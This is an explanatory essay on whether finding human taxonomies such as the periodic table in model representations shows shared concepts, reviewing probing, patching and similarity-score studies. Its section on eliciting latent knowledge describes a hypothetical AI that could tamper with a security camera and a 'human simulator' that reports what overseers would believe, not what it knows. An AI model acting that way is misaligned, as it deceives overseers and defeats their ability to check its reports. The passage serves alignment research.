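# Does recovering a human taxonomy inside a model show that it shares our concepts?

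## The inference from matching geometry to shared concepts

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers before producing an output. Researchers sometimes find a familiar scientific classification in those numbers. For example, the numbers for chlorine are similar to those for bromine, the numbers for sodium are similar to those for potassium, and the overall pattern resembles the periodic table. Some researchers conclude from this that the network has learned the concepts behind the classification.

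An early case comes from chemistry. Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, ran Word2Vec over more than three million abstracts of materials research. Word2Vec learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours, and these lists reflected the underlying structure of the periodic table. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, said that the algorithm "learned concepts like the periodic table and the crystal structure of metals". *S2SNet* (2023) presents a network for discovering superconductors and plots the network's numbers for each element. Halogens cluster together, as do actinoids, and the paper concludes that the network "learns the common intuition in chemistry". Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured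 Knowledge in LLMs*, reported that the elements lie on a three-dimensional spiral inside Llama, a family of language models from Meta.

People make the same inference about ordinary objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgments by people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out. The judgments covered 1,854 objects, and a statistical method reduced each group's answers to 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones, and some, such as "animal-related", were easy to name.

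The closeness of a network's vectors for the halogens supports the much larger claim that the network has the concept of a halogen only if a good deal else is true.

### Six elements in a plane

A *representation* is the vector (the list of numbers) of internal activations that a model produces for an input, or the stored vector for a word or an atom. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. Two entries are enough to see how the method works, so suppose that a model gives six elements these invented vectors:

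| Element | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1 | 1 |
| Sodium | 2 | 1 |
| Potassium | 3 | 1 |
| Fluorine | 1 | 5 |
| Chlorine | 2 | 5 |
| Bromine | 3 | 5 |

The *geometry* of a set of representations is its distances, directions and shapes. Here sodium lies 1 unit from lithium and 4 units from chlorine. Directions also carry information. The step from lithium to sodium is (1, 0), and so is the step from fluorine to chlorine.

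A *taxonomy* is a human scheme that sorts things into classes, with or without levels. We can get one from the six points by joining any two that lie less than 2 units apart. This gives two clusters, one with the alkali metals lithium, sodium and potassium, and the other with the halogens fluorine, chlorine and bromine. The two clusters come from different columns of the periodic table.

Another way is to train a *probe*, a small, usually linear model that predicts a property from representations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With weights of 0 and 1 and a constant of −3, it gives −2 for every alkali metal and +2 for every halogen. A researcher would fit the weights on four of the labeled elements and test the probe on the other two.

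Either way the researcher has a *recovered taxonomy*: a human taxonomy that someone can read off a model's geometry by some stated procedure. The words "stated procedure" matter more than they seem to. A probe that looks at the first number recovers the rows of the periodic table instead of the columns, since lithium and fluorine share a row, as do sodium and chlorine, and potassium and bromine. Clustering can go the same way. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, gives a standard measure of the distance between two things *a* and *b*:

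Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(b)|

Each weight wᵢ sets how much the i-th entry counts toward the distance between two points. With both weights at 1, the six points fall into columns. Lowering the second weight to 1/8, without changing the model, puts lithium half a unit from fluorine and a full unit from sodium, so a cut-off of 0.75 groups the points into three rows.

Real studies involve more such choices. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use the term "linking hypothesis" for an assumption that connects something measurable in a model to something in human cognition. One of their examples is treating closeness in a vector space as similarity in thought. They point out that the result can depend on which layer the researcher picks, how the software splits words into pieces, and whether a category's vector comes from its name or from an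 average over its members. The chosen measure of distance is not guaranteed to have any psychological meaning.

### Three ways to share a concept

Philosophers have many theories of concepts, as Otsuka remarks. As a rough working definition, a concept is what a thinker or system uses to sort, infer and refer. Two parties can therefore share a concept in three senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

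A model and a person may sort the same cases together. *Ontology*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum with much writing on AI safety, gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose concepts of a chair cover two very similar sets of possible objects. This overlap makes it easy for Alice to talk to Bob and predict how he will make sense of the world. Logicians would say that the two concepts have nearly the same extent.

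The category may also play the same role in prediction and inference for the model as for us. Otsuka traces this view of concepts to the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who held that a concept is a set of constraints among features rather than just a collection of them. For example, someone who has the concept of an animal expects its way of breathing to suit its way of moving, and someone who has the concept of a halogen expects a new halogen to react with sodium and form a salt.

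Finally, the two concepts may refer to the same thing in the world.

The first kind of sharing can occur without the other two. A program that contains no chemistry could sort elements only by whether their English names end in "-ine". It would put fluorine, chlorine, bromine, iodine, astatine and tennessine in one class and the other 112 elements in another. The first class would match the halogen column of the periodic table exactly, because chemists give names in that column that ending. But the program couldn't predict what chlorine does to sodium, and its class would consist of words rather than elements. If it were given the German names, such as Chlor and Brom, the class would be empty. A language model could also use spelling, because it receives elements as strings of text.

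A model can also make the same inferences we do while its concepts refer to different things, though this is less obvious. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical agent whose programmers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. Its model of the world marks each carbon atom with the integer 6, and a 6 bonded to exactly four other 6s counts as diamond. The model gets all the chemistry right. Arbital also considers what a diamond-making agent should do once it learns of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The agent's earlier successes do not settle whether such an atom counts as carbon.

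Geometry is most directly evidence about how a model sorts things. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on cognitive science, gives one reason to want evidence beyond sorting. It describes current models as succeeding and failing in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and suggests that these patterns point to something essential in what people mean by "concept".

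### The steps of the inference

Written out in full, with the practical conclusion that AI-safety researchers would like to draw from it, the inference has seven steps.

1. *The match is not chance.* An analyst who tries enough layers, projections and ways of colouring the dots will sooner or later see a familiar pattern in noise. The step fails if randomly shuffled labels match about as well as the true ones. Lei and Cooper included shuffled controls in their work on Llama, and these did poorly.

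2. *The model did not merely copy the structure from our texts.* Chemists write about chlorine and bromine in similar sentences, so the table may already be present in *co-occurrence statistics*, the counts of how often pairs of words appear near each other. If those counts alone produce the same geometry, the match says a lot about chemical prose and little about the model. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) tested a version of this worry. Language models agreed with one another far more when they processed words in real contexts than in scrambled ones, and static word vectors built from co-occurrence did not reach that level either. Raw word counts are therefore not the whole story, but the texts still could be, since the models all learned from human writing. Copying can also be blunter. *Recreation of the Periodic Table with an Unsupervised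 Machine Learning Algorithm* (2019) starts from 39 features of each element, and one of the 39 is the element's row in the periodic table.

3. *The geometry fits this scheme better than its rivals.* Chemists have drawn the elements in many *layouts*, of which the 18-column wall chart is only the best known. The 2019 algorithm arranged the same 39 features both as a square table and as a cone. When several layouts fit about equally well, a researcher who tested one of them has no grounds for naming it as the model's own.

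4. *The scheme marks something real.* Philosophers speak of a *natural kind* where a grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than the interests of those who classify. An alphabetical list of the elements is a human scheme too, and a model could reproduce it flawlessly. That would show that the model had picked up a convention, and would give no reason to expect the same grouping in a system that learned from other data.

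5. *Equal structure means equal concept.* The "-ine" program already tells against this. So do the six points in the plane. Exchange lithium with fluorine, sodium with chlorine and potassium with bromine, and every distance stays as it was. The distances alone cannot tell a researcher which cluster is the metals.

6. *The model uses the category.* A successful probe shows that a researcher can extract a property, which the model itself may never draw on. The usual test is an *intervention*: researchers change a representation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Suppose they push sodium's vector over to the halogen side and the model goes on describing a soft metal that reacts with water. Then the position they changed was doing no work, at least for that answer. Shah and colleagues ask for interventions for a similar reason, since two systems can produce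 similar outputs by different internal computations.

7. *People can rely on the category to find or read out what the model knows.* This asks for more than a category that works on the examples in the study. It has to keep its meaning in situations where nobody can check the answer, and it fails if the match holds only for textbook cases.

Not everybody needs all seven. Jain was most interested in pointing materials scientists to things they should study but haven't. For that purpose, the vectors only have to predict well, whether or not the algorithm has the concept of a thermoelectric material.

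### What a positive answer would be good for

The last step also matters for *ontology identification*, the problem of finding what our words refer to in a system's own model of the world. A system's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. The standard example is Arbital's diamond-making agent. Its designers can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and still not know which part of the agent's model represents diamond.

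*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem, known as ELK, of getting a system to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the screen shows a diamond whatever has happened in the room. The model must represent the tampering in some way to predict that picture correctly, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

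The obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions, using cases where people are sure of the truth. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different results of such training. A "direct translator" reports in human terms what the model has inferred about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. As long as the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, the two give identical answers throughout training. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

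In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that formalises this worry: no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem does not rule out that such training might work by luck, nor does it cover methods that look inside the model. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the original problem, told entrants in its call for solutions, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that they would probably need to "open up the black box".

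A recovered taxonomy is therefore appealing because it is evidence about the model's internals. If a model's categories are close to ours, the translation between them can be short. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, while the model has a variable for what occupies each point in space. A simple search over the points for the diamond translates the model's variables into the person's. If the model divides the world in an unfamiliar way, Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated the translation could become, and training that favours simple solutions may then produce the human simulator instead.

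"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) left open whether large language models think mostly in human concepts that researchers had yet to locate, or do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation. Finding the periodic table in a model's vectors favours the first possibility, but this evidence comes from an easy part of the problem, where anyone can look up the answer, such as whether chlorine is a halogen. In the paper's vault example, the people watching have only a camera and no independent way to check what it shows.

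## The periodic table inside the Llama models

The claim that the elements lie on a three-dimensional spiral inside Llama rests mainly on one experiment, which Lei and Cooper (2025) describe in full in *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* They replaced part of the model's internal activity with an artificial vector computed from a spiral, and checked whether the model gave the right atomic number. Its answer was often right or close. How much this supports the spiral depends on what other shapes they tried and how well those worked.

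### From prompts to vectors

Lei and Cooper worked with the first 50 elements, from hydrogen to tin. They left out the heavier ones because a smaller Llama model sometimes got facts about them wrong, and they wanted to study knowledge that the models definitely had. Each element has an atomic number (its count of protons), a group (its column in the table, from 1 to 18) and a period (its row). Lei and Cooper put the elements and their properties into 11 templates for the model to continue, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and into 11 questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?"

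Llama receives a prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. The 70-billion-parameter model in the main experiment has 80 layers. After each layer, every token has its own vector. Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole prompt, so the researchers collected that one.

Lei and Cooper first plotted these vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat page so that near neighbours stay together. The plot had 550 points, one for each element in each of the 11 continuation templates. In the first layer, prompts with the same wording clustered together, whatever the element. By layer 50, each element had its own tight cluster. Chemically similar elements lay close to one another, although the prompts asked only for atomic numbers. The groups were also arranged in sequence around a loop, which t-SNE was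 not set to look for. But t-SNE plots change with their settings, and Lei and Cooper use this one only to motivate what follows.

### Rebuilding an element from a spiral

For the main experiment they chose the shapes in advance. Chemists have sometimes drawn the elements on spirals, among many other layouts, and Lei and Cooper wanted to know whether Llama had picked up something similar. They write *r* for the atomic number, *g* for the group and *p* for the row, and turn the group into an angle:

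θ = 2πg / 18

One full turn covers the 18 groups, at 20 degrees each. On the simplest spiral, an element has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, *r*), where θ is its group's angle around the central axis and *r* is its atomic number. Sodium, number 11 in group 1, is at (0.94, 0.34, 11). Potassium, number 19 in the same group, is directly above it at (0.94, 0.34, 19). Neon, number 10 in group 18, is at (1, 0, 10), beside sodium, although the two are at opposite ends of the wall chart. Another version multiplies the cosine and sine by *r*, so the spiral widens as it rises.

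The researchers then tested whether such coordinates are enough to rebuild the model's vector for an element that they had left out. With sodium as the missing element, the procedure goes like this:

1. Compress every vector to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.
2. Use the other 49 elements to fit a linear map, with weights *W* and constants *b*, from the 30 numbers to the spiral coordinates.
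3. Average the 49 compressed vectors to get h̄, and calculate where the map puts this average: z = W h̄ + b.
4. Find the smallest change to the average that moves it from *z* to sodium's coordinates, f₀, and expand the result to a full-length vector: ĥ = P⁻¹(h̄ + W⁺(f₀ − z)). The term W⁺ runs the map backwards, and P⁻¹ undoes the compression.
5. Give the model the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", which names no element, and at layer 20 replace the last token's vector with ĥ. Researchers call this replacement *patching*.

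If the model continues with "11", the artificial vector has worked. Leaving sodium out of the fit is essential because the map has 31 adjustable numbers for each coordinate and only 49 elements to fit, so it could match even arbitrary coordinates fairly well on those elements.

Lei and Cooper chose layer 20 by trying the layers one by one. Errors fell until about layer 20, stayed level, and rose sharply after layer 30, where the model began to produce words instead of numbers. They tested the layers with the widening spiral, so the choice may favour that shape a little.

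### How the shapes scored

An answer counted as a success if it was within 2 of the true atomic number. A model that always answered "25" would succeed for elements 23 to 27, or 5 of the 50 elements (10%). Random guesses between 1 and 50 would do about as well.

Lei and Cooper ran ten versions of the procedure. The R² column is another measure of accuracy. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

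| Coordinates | Shape | Within 2 of the truth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| r cos θ, r sin θ, r | Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| cos θ, sin θ, r | Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| r cos θ, r sin θ, p | Widening turns, with the row as height | 62% | 0.67 |
| cos θ, sin θ, p | Circles, with the row as height | 60% | 0.51 |
| r, g, p | Grid without any angle | 48% | 0.81 |
| r cos θ, r sin θ | Flat spiral | 40% | −0.14 |
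| r | Straight line without any angle | 38% | 0.89 |
| cos θ, sin θ, r | Spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| r | Line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| r cos θ, r sin θ, r | Widening spiral, plain numbers instead of elements | 48% | −0.49 |

The line fitted to shuffled atomic numbers scored exactly the same as a constant guess. So the match with the true numbers can't be explained by a procedure flexible enough to fit any labels.

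The versions without an angle are a harder test for the spiral, because the model was asked for the atomic number, which the researchers had to enter to compute an element's place on the spiral (r = 11 for sodium). A plain line of increasing atomic numbers also contains the answer, but none of the periodic table's structure, and it scored 38%. The grid, which adds the group and row as ordinary numbers, scored 48%. Bending the groups into a circle, so that group 18 comes next to group 1, raised the score to 70%.

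A result that gets less attention better supports periodic structure. The coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, p) leave out the atomic number, yet they scored 60%, well above the line that contains it. Group and row together still identify one element, but getting from "group 1, row 3" to 11 requires knowing the table. With only 50 elements, each percentage has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so chance could explain the gap between 60% and 72%, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 38% and 72%.

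The version with shuffled angles kept the true atomic numbers but still fell to 20%, below the plain line's 38%, because the procedure also had to fit the false angles, which pushed the vector in meaningless directions. Comparing 70% with 20% therefore exaggerates how much the true angles contribute, and comparing 70% with the line's 38% is fairer.

The ranking also depends on the measure. The straight line has a higher R² than every spiral and the highest correlation with the truth, 0.96 against 0.90 for the widening spiral. The widening spiral is right more often, but its misses are larger. The R² values imply that when it missed by more than 2 places, it was typically about 11 places off, compared with about 6 for the line.

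Lei and Cooper prefer the count of near misses because of how the model seems to represent numbers. They estimated the vectors that the model's last layer would need to output each number from 1 to 50. Numbers close in value mostly had similar vectors, but beyond that the distances became erratic. The vector for 10, for example, was closer to the one for 40 than to the one for 21, so an error of 30 may be no worse inside the model than an error of 11. This argument is sensible, but the example also hints at another explanation for part of the result, since 10 and 40 end in the same digit.

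### Cycles of eighteen and cycles of ten

Language models have circular structure for ordinary numbers, too. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J, an older open model, the whole numbers from 0 to 360. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating waves, to the activations. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out. They added a cycle of 100, partly because it was also strong and partly because we count in tens. They modeled each number as a point on a *helix*, a shape like a coiled spring, but built from a straight line and four circles rather than a line and one circle.

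Kantamneni and Tegmark took most of their cycle lengths from the model before fitting anything. They then patched the fitted helix into addition problems, much as Lei and Cooper patched their spirals. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's own activation. Patching in a polynomial, a smooth curve with the same number of terms as the helix, raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

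In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched even more widely. They trained probes on addition for every cycle length from 1 to 150 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small relative of the model with the spiral. They reliably found cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 18.

Lei and Cooper think this contrast supports their claim. They argue that cycles of 10 reflect a human convention about writing numbers, while a cycle of 18 that appears for elements but not for bare numbers must come from some physical or semantic regularity. As a control, they used the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number", with the numbers 1 to 50 in place of the elements. The widening spiral scored 48% for numbers and 72% for elements.

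The difference is real evidence, but the 48% on plain numbers, which have no chemistry, is still nearly five times the chance rate. The researchers did not report how the straight line does on plain numbers, so it's unclear whether the 18-step angle helped, hurt, or made no difference there. The prompts also differ in more than their subject, because the one about numerals is an odd sentence that a model might complete less reliably whatever shape the researchers used.

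A more serious gap is that the paper fixed the cycle at 18 and never tried 10 on the elements. A cycle of 10 matters because the model had to answer with a number in decimal notation. The angle 2πr/10 depends only on the last digit of the atomic number and has nothing to do with chemistry. If a spiral with that angle had also scored 70%, the natural conclusion would be that the model needs extra information about the number it is about to write, and that the group angle is one way of supplying it. If it had scored 40%, the case for a chemical spiral would be far stronger.

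Feucht and colleagues found something like this problem in the smaller Llama. The model represents the months in one circle and the weekdays in another, but it doesn't use the circle of months for addition. To work out which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

### Groups and rows without the spiral

Lei and Cooper also trained linear probes, which don't assume a spiral. Each prompt mentioned the property that the probe had to predict, so the probe for groups used prompts like "The group of Al is". In the middle layers, the group probe was right about 60% of the time and the row probe about 70%. In the last layers, both were close to 100%. Always guessing group 1, the most common group among the first 50 elements, would be right 10% of the time.

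The near-perfect figure at the end is unsurprising, because by then the model is about to write the group number and the probe can detect it. The middle layers are more interesting. Most of the errors there were near misses, such as placing a group 5 element in group 6. Probes that predicted the group as a quantity, rather than choosing among 18 classes, also did well in those layers. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold a continuous scale with blurred boundaries between groups, which later layers turn into distinct categories.

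This fits a scale from 1 to 18 better than a circle. On a circle, group 18 is next to group 1, so blurring should also produce confusion between noble gases and alkali metals, far from the diagonal. A scale of group numbers also need not reflect chemical similarity. Chlorine and argon are in groups 17 and 18, but chlorine is highly reactive and argon is almost inert.

The comparison between models also suggests that numerals affect the results. When the probe chose the group, it scored below 40% on Llama 2 7B and above 80% on Llama 3.1 8B, but it did about equally well on both when it predicted the group as a quantity. Lei and Cooper suspect that the cause is how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 2 splits "12" into "1" and "2", so its next token is the same for group 12 as for group 1. If they are right, tokenization caused a large difference in how well a probe recovers a chemical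 category.

How they divided the data also matters. They describe five-fold cross-validation on the activations, in which a probe learns from four fifths of the data and predicts the rest, with each fifth used once as the test set. That description doesn't specify whether all the prompts about one element stayed together. If prompts about aluminium fell on both sides of the split, a probe could assign them to group 13 by recognising aluminium, without using any feature that aluminium shares with boron or gallium. Keeping each element's prompts together would rule this out, but the test would be hard because ten of the 18 groups have only two members among the first 50 elements.

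Lei and Cooper also tested more directly whether the model connects the properties with one another. They asked about one property and probed for a different one, using pairs without a direct linear relationship so that a probe could not just rescale one into the other. About halfway through the network, these probes did better than probes at the element's name, before the prompt had mentioned any property. Asking about one property therefore seems to make related ones easier to recover. The advantage disappeared beyond about 60% of the network's depth, as the vectors became more specific to the question asked.

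### What they found and what they supplied

Lei and Cooper conclude that a model trained only on text has organised its chemical knowledge much as chemists do, and they call this knowledge "reflective of inherent natural order". There is a reasonable case for that reading, because their artificial vectors worked for elements outside the fit, scrambled labels did badly, and the same properties turned up in probes that had no spiral built in. They acknowledge that their "hypothesis-driven validation of geometric structures may oversimplify" the model's non-linear interactions.

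That limitation deserves more weight than the article gives it. The abstract says that the researchers "observe" a spiral, but they supplied the spiral themselves. They observed that vectors built from a spiral made the model give roughly the right number more often than vectors built from the other shapes they tried. Their picture of the spiral plots the model's answers in the chosen coordinates, where correct answers fall on a spiral by construction. The elements also formed a spiral in *Recreation of the Periodic Table with an Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithm*, where the researchers had provided a cone to put them on.

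They also supplied the number 18, which comes from one layout of the table, the wall chart. The angle depends on an element's column number, and the chart's short upper rows have a gap in the middle, so beryllium, in group 2, is at 40 degrees, while the next element, boron, in group 13, is at 260 degrees. The elements advance by an even 20 degrees each only from potassium onward. Another layout would give a different curve that might score just as well.

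The experiment can't distinguish a well-rounded spiral from one squashed almost flat. If the researchers had multiplied the height coordinate by a hundred, the fitted map would have changed to match, and the patched vectors, the model's answers and every score would have been the same. The scores also don't measure how much of the variation among the elements' vectors lies in the spiral's three dimensions and how much in the other 27 that the compression kept.

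Such details are easily lost when other researchers cite the result. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) summarises it in one sentence and treats it as established that representations of the periodic table organise into a 3D spiral.

Several tests would be easy to add. The most useful would be to repeat the patches with other cycle lengths, and with smooth curves such as (r, r², r³) that have three coordinates and no cycle. Reshuffling the labels many times, instead of reporting a single score for each kind of reshuffling, would show how much the control scores vary by chance.

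The heavier elements would be a better test of the periodic table result than the first 50. The lanthanides, which follow barium, are a run of similar metals that the usual wall chart prints in a separate strip underneath because they don't fit into its 18 columns. The formula for θ has no obvious value for most of them. A model that had learned only the column numbers would have little basis for placing them, while one that had learned how the elements behave should place them near one another.

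The researchers scored every patch on the atomic number, which a model could get right even if it encoded little else about the element. They did not patch in an element and then ask about its chemistry.

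## How a match is scored, and how much of it is chance

Lei and Cooper judged their spiral by the answers Llama gave when they patched it in. Most studies of shared structure instead take two sets of vectors for the same items, or one set of vectors and a table of human similarity ratings, and calculate a single number for how well the two geometries agree. That number means little without a score for unrelated data to compare it with, because two sets of pure noise can reach 0.99 out of 1 on one popular measure.

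### Three scores

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares two lists of distances. Fifty elements make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. A researcher measures how far apart the members of each pair are in both systems, ranks the pairs from closest to farthest in each, and correlates the ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D₁), rank(D₂))

D₁ and D₂ are the two lists of distances. A score of 1 means that all 1,225 pairs are in the same order by distance in both systems. RSA uses only that order, so multiplying one system's long distances by ten doesn't change the score as long as the order stays the same.

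*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also takes account of size. The researcher subtracts the average vector from every item's vector, which centres the cloud of points on zero. Then, for every two items, the researcher multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the inner product, is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The inner products fill a square table K for one system and L for the other, and CKA measures how well the tables match:

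CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Turning or enlarging a whole cloud leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* uses distances only to find each item's k closest companions. If N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the companions of item i in the two systems, the score is the average share that they have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

It ignores how close the neighbours are and how everything farther away is arranged.

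The six invented vectors from the first section show how the scores can disagree. Suppose a second model has the same six points, but lithium has swapped places with sodium, and fluorine with chlorine. The second model has lost the order of the elements down each column, and potassium's nearest neighbour is now lithium instead of sodium. With k = 2, the neighbour overlap is still 1, because every element's two nearest neighbours are still the other members of its column. CKA is 0.98, because the wide gap between metals and halogens dominates both tables. RSA drops to 0.87.

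Conversely, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two representations can put all their distances in exactly the same order, and so agree on every neighbour, while their CKA is close to zero.

### What noise scores

Unrelated vectors score noticeably above zero on CKA because of the diagonal of each table, which holds each item's inner product with itself. That is the vector's squared length, which is always positive. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so all the other cells are small by comparison. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, whatever the items are, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score.

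*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for the chance score. For n items represented by two sets of random d-dimensional vectors, the score is about d / (d + n + 1). With 50 items and 8,192 dimensions, a realistic width for a large language model, that is 8,192 / 8,243, or about 0.99.

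The neighbour score is much better. With 50 items and k = 5, each item has 49 possible neighbours, so each of its five neighbours in the first system has a 5 in 49 chance of being among its five in the second. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about 0.10, regardless of width. RSA is a correlation, so it averages zero for unrelated data, although a single result can be far from zero when there are few items.

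*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives general formulas for the chance level. For CKA and related "spectral" scores, it grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width of the vectors and n is the number of items, so wider models look more alike on these scores simply because they are wider. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1). The d/n rule is an approximation for vectors that are narrow compared with the number of items. In the example above, it would give 164, although the score cannot exceed 1.

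The 0.99 is a worst case, because it assumes that the vectors are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all 8,192 directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi and colleagues give the chance score in that case as √(P₁P₂) / (n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two sets of vectors vary, and n is the number of elements. If the vectors for 50 elements effectively vary in ten directions in both systems, chance CKA is 10/49, or 0.20. A reader therefore can't tell whether a CKA of 0.6 is impressive without knowing the chance score.

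Murphy and colleagues show how this can mislead. They compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people who saw the same photographs. Ordinary CKA scores were high, and stayed nearly as high after the researchers shuffled the recordings so that the photographs and brain responses no longer matched. A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes the diagonal's contribution. It gave zero for the shuffled data, a small positive score for the matched brain scans, and zero for a second type of recording, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

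The correction can make the score too low. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual debiased score can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations if researchers sample only some of the items and some of the neurons. This matters more for brains, where recordings capture a small fraction of the neurons, than for language models, where researchers can read every entry of a vector.

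### Searching the layers, and the shuffling remedy

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models should match, so many compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. A model with 80 layers and one with 24 make 1,920 pairs. The best of 1,920 chance scores will be higher than a typical one, so deeper models also look more alike. Gröger and colleagues showed this with artificial models made of random numbers, whose best score was higher with 128 layers than with 2. This inflation adds to the inflation from width, but it grows slowly. In their bound, going from 100 pairs of layers to 10,000 raises it by a factor of only 1.4.

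Their remedy works for any score and needs no formula:

1. Calculate the score exactly as the study will report it, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the items in one system, so that chlorine in one lines up with, say, tin in the other. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Repeat the whole calculation on the shuffled data, including the search, a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
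5. Rescale the observed score to (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace negative results with zero.

If the observed score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. A perfect match still scores 1. Picking the best pair of layers also inflates the score, so correcting each pair separately beforehand isn't enough.

Beating a shuffled baseline shows much less than a researcher may want to claim, because shuffling destroys every relation among the items at once. In Lei and Cooper's experiment, even a simple line of atomic numbers easily beat its shuffled version, so a model that represented only the order of the elements could pass this kind of test. To support a claim about the periodic table, a study needs a baseline that keeps the order of the elements and scrambles only the columns. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees assume interchangeable items, and that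 grouped items require restricted shuffles. This warning applies to chemical elements because they come in families.

### Do models converge?

Gröger and colleagues developed the remedy to re-examine the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a well-known claim that Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. They hypothesized that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If the hypothesis is right, finding a familiar taxonomy inside a model is less surprising, since any capable learner might arrive at it. Whether those learners would then share concepts is a separate, philosophical question.

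The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model had in common, using the layers that matched best. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the study with 204 pairs of models and added the shuffling correction. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced this to 0.45, and the researchers saw no systematic increase with size. Other global scores also lost their trends, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed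 a weaker *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Even this may be too generous, because 1,024 items is a small collection. If it has only one other picture of a car, both models will pick that picture as the neighbour of a car because nothing else is closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections, where a vision model might pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62.

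An overlap of 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times the chance level for 15 million items, so the models share something. Koepke and colleagues argue that they mostly share coarse categories. When they counted the closest 1% of the collection as an item's neighbours, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

The researchers also tested photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, using detailed captions. Measured by CKA, image and text models agreed 83 to 92% as much as vision models agreed with each other, but only 51 to 58% as much when measured by RSA. The measures differ because CKA gives most of its weight to a few dominant directions, with three carrying 80% of the weight. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only those three directions and fell to 0.55 when they added the rest. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

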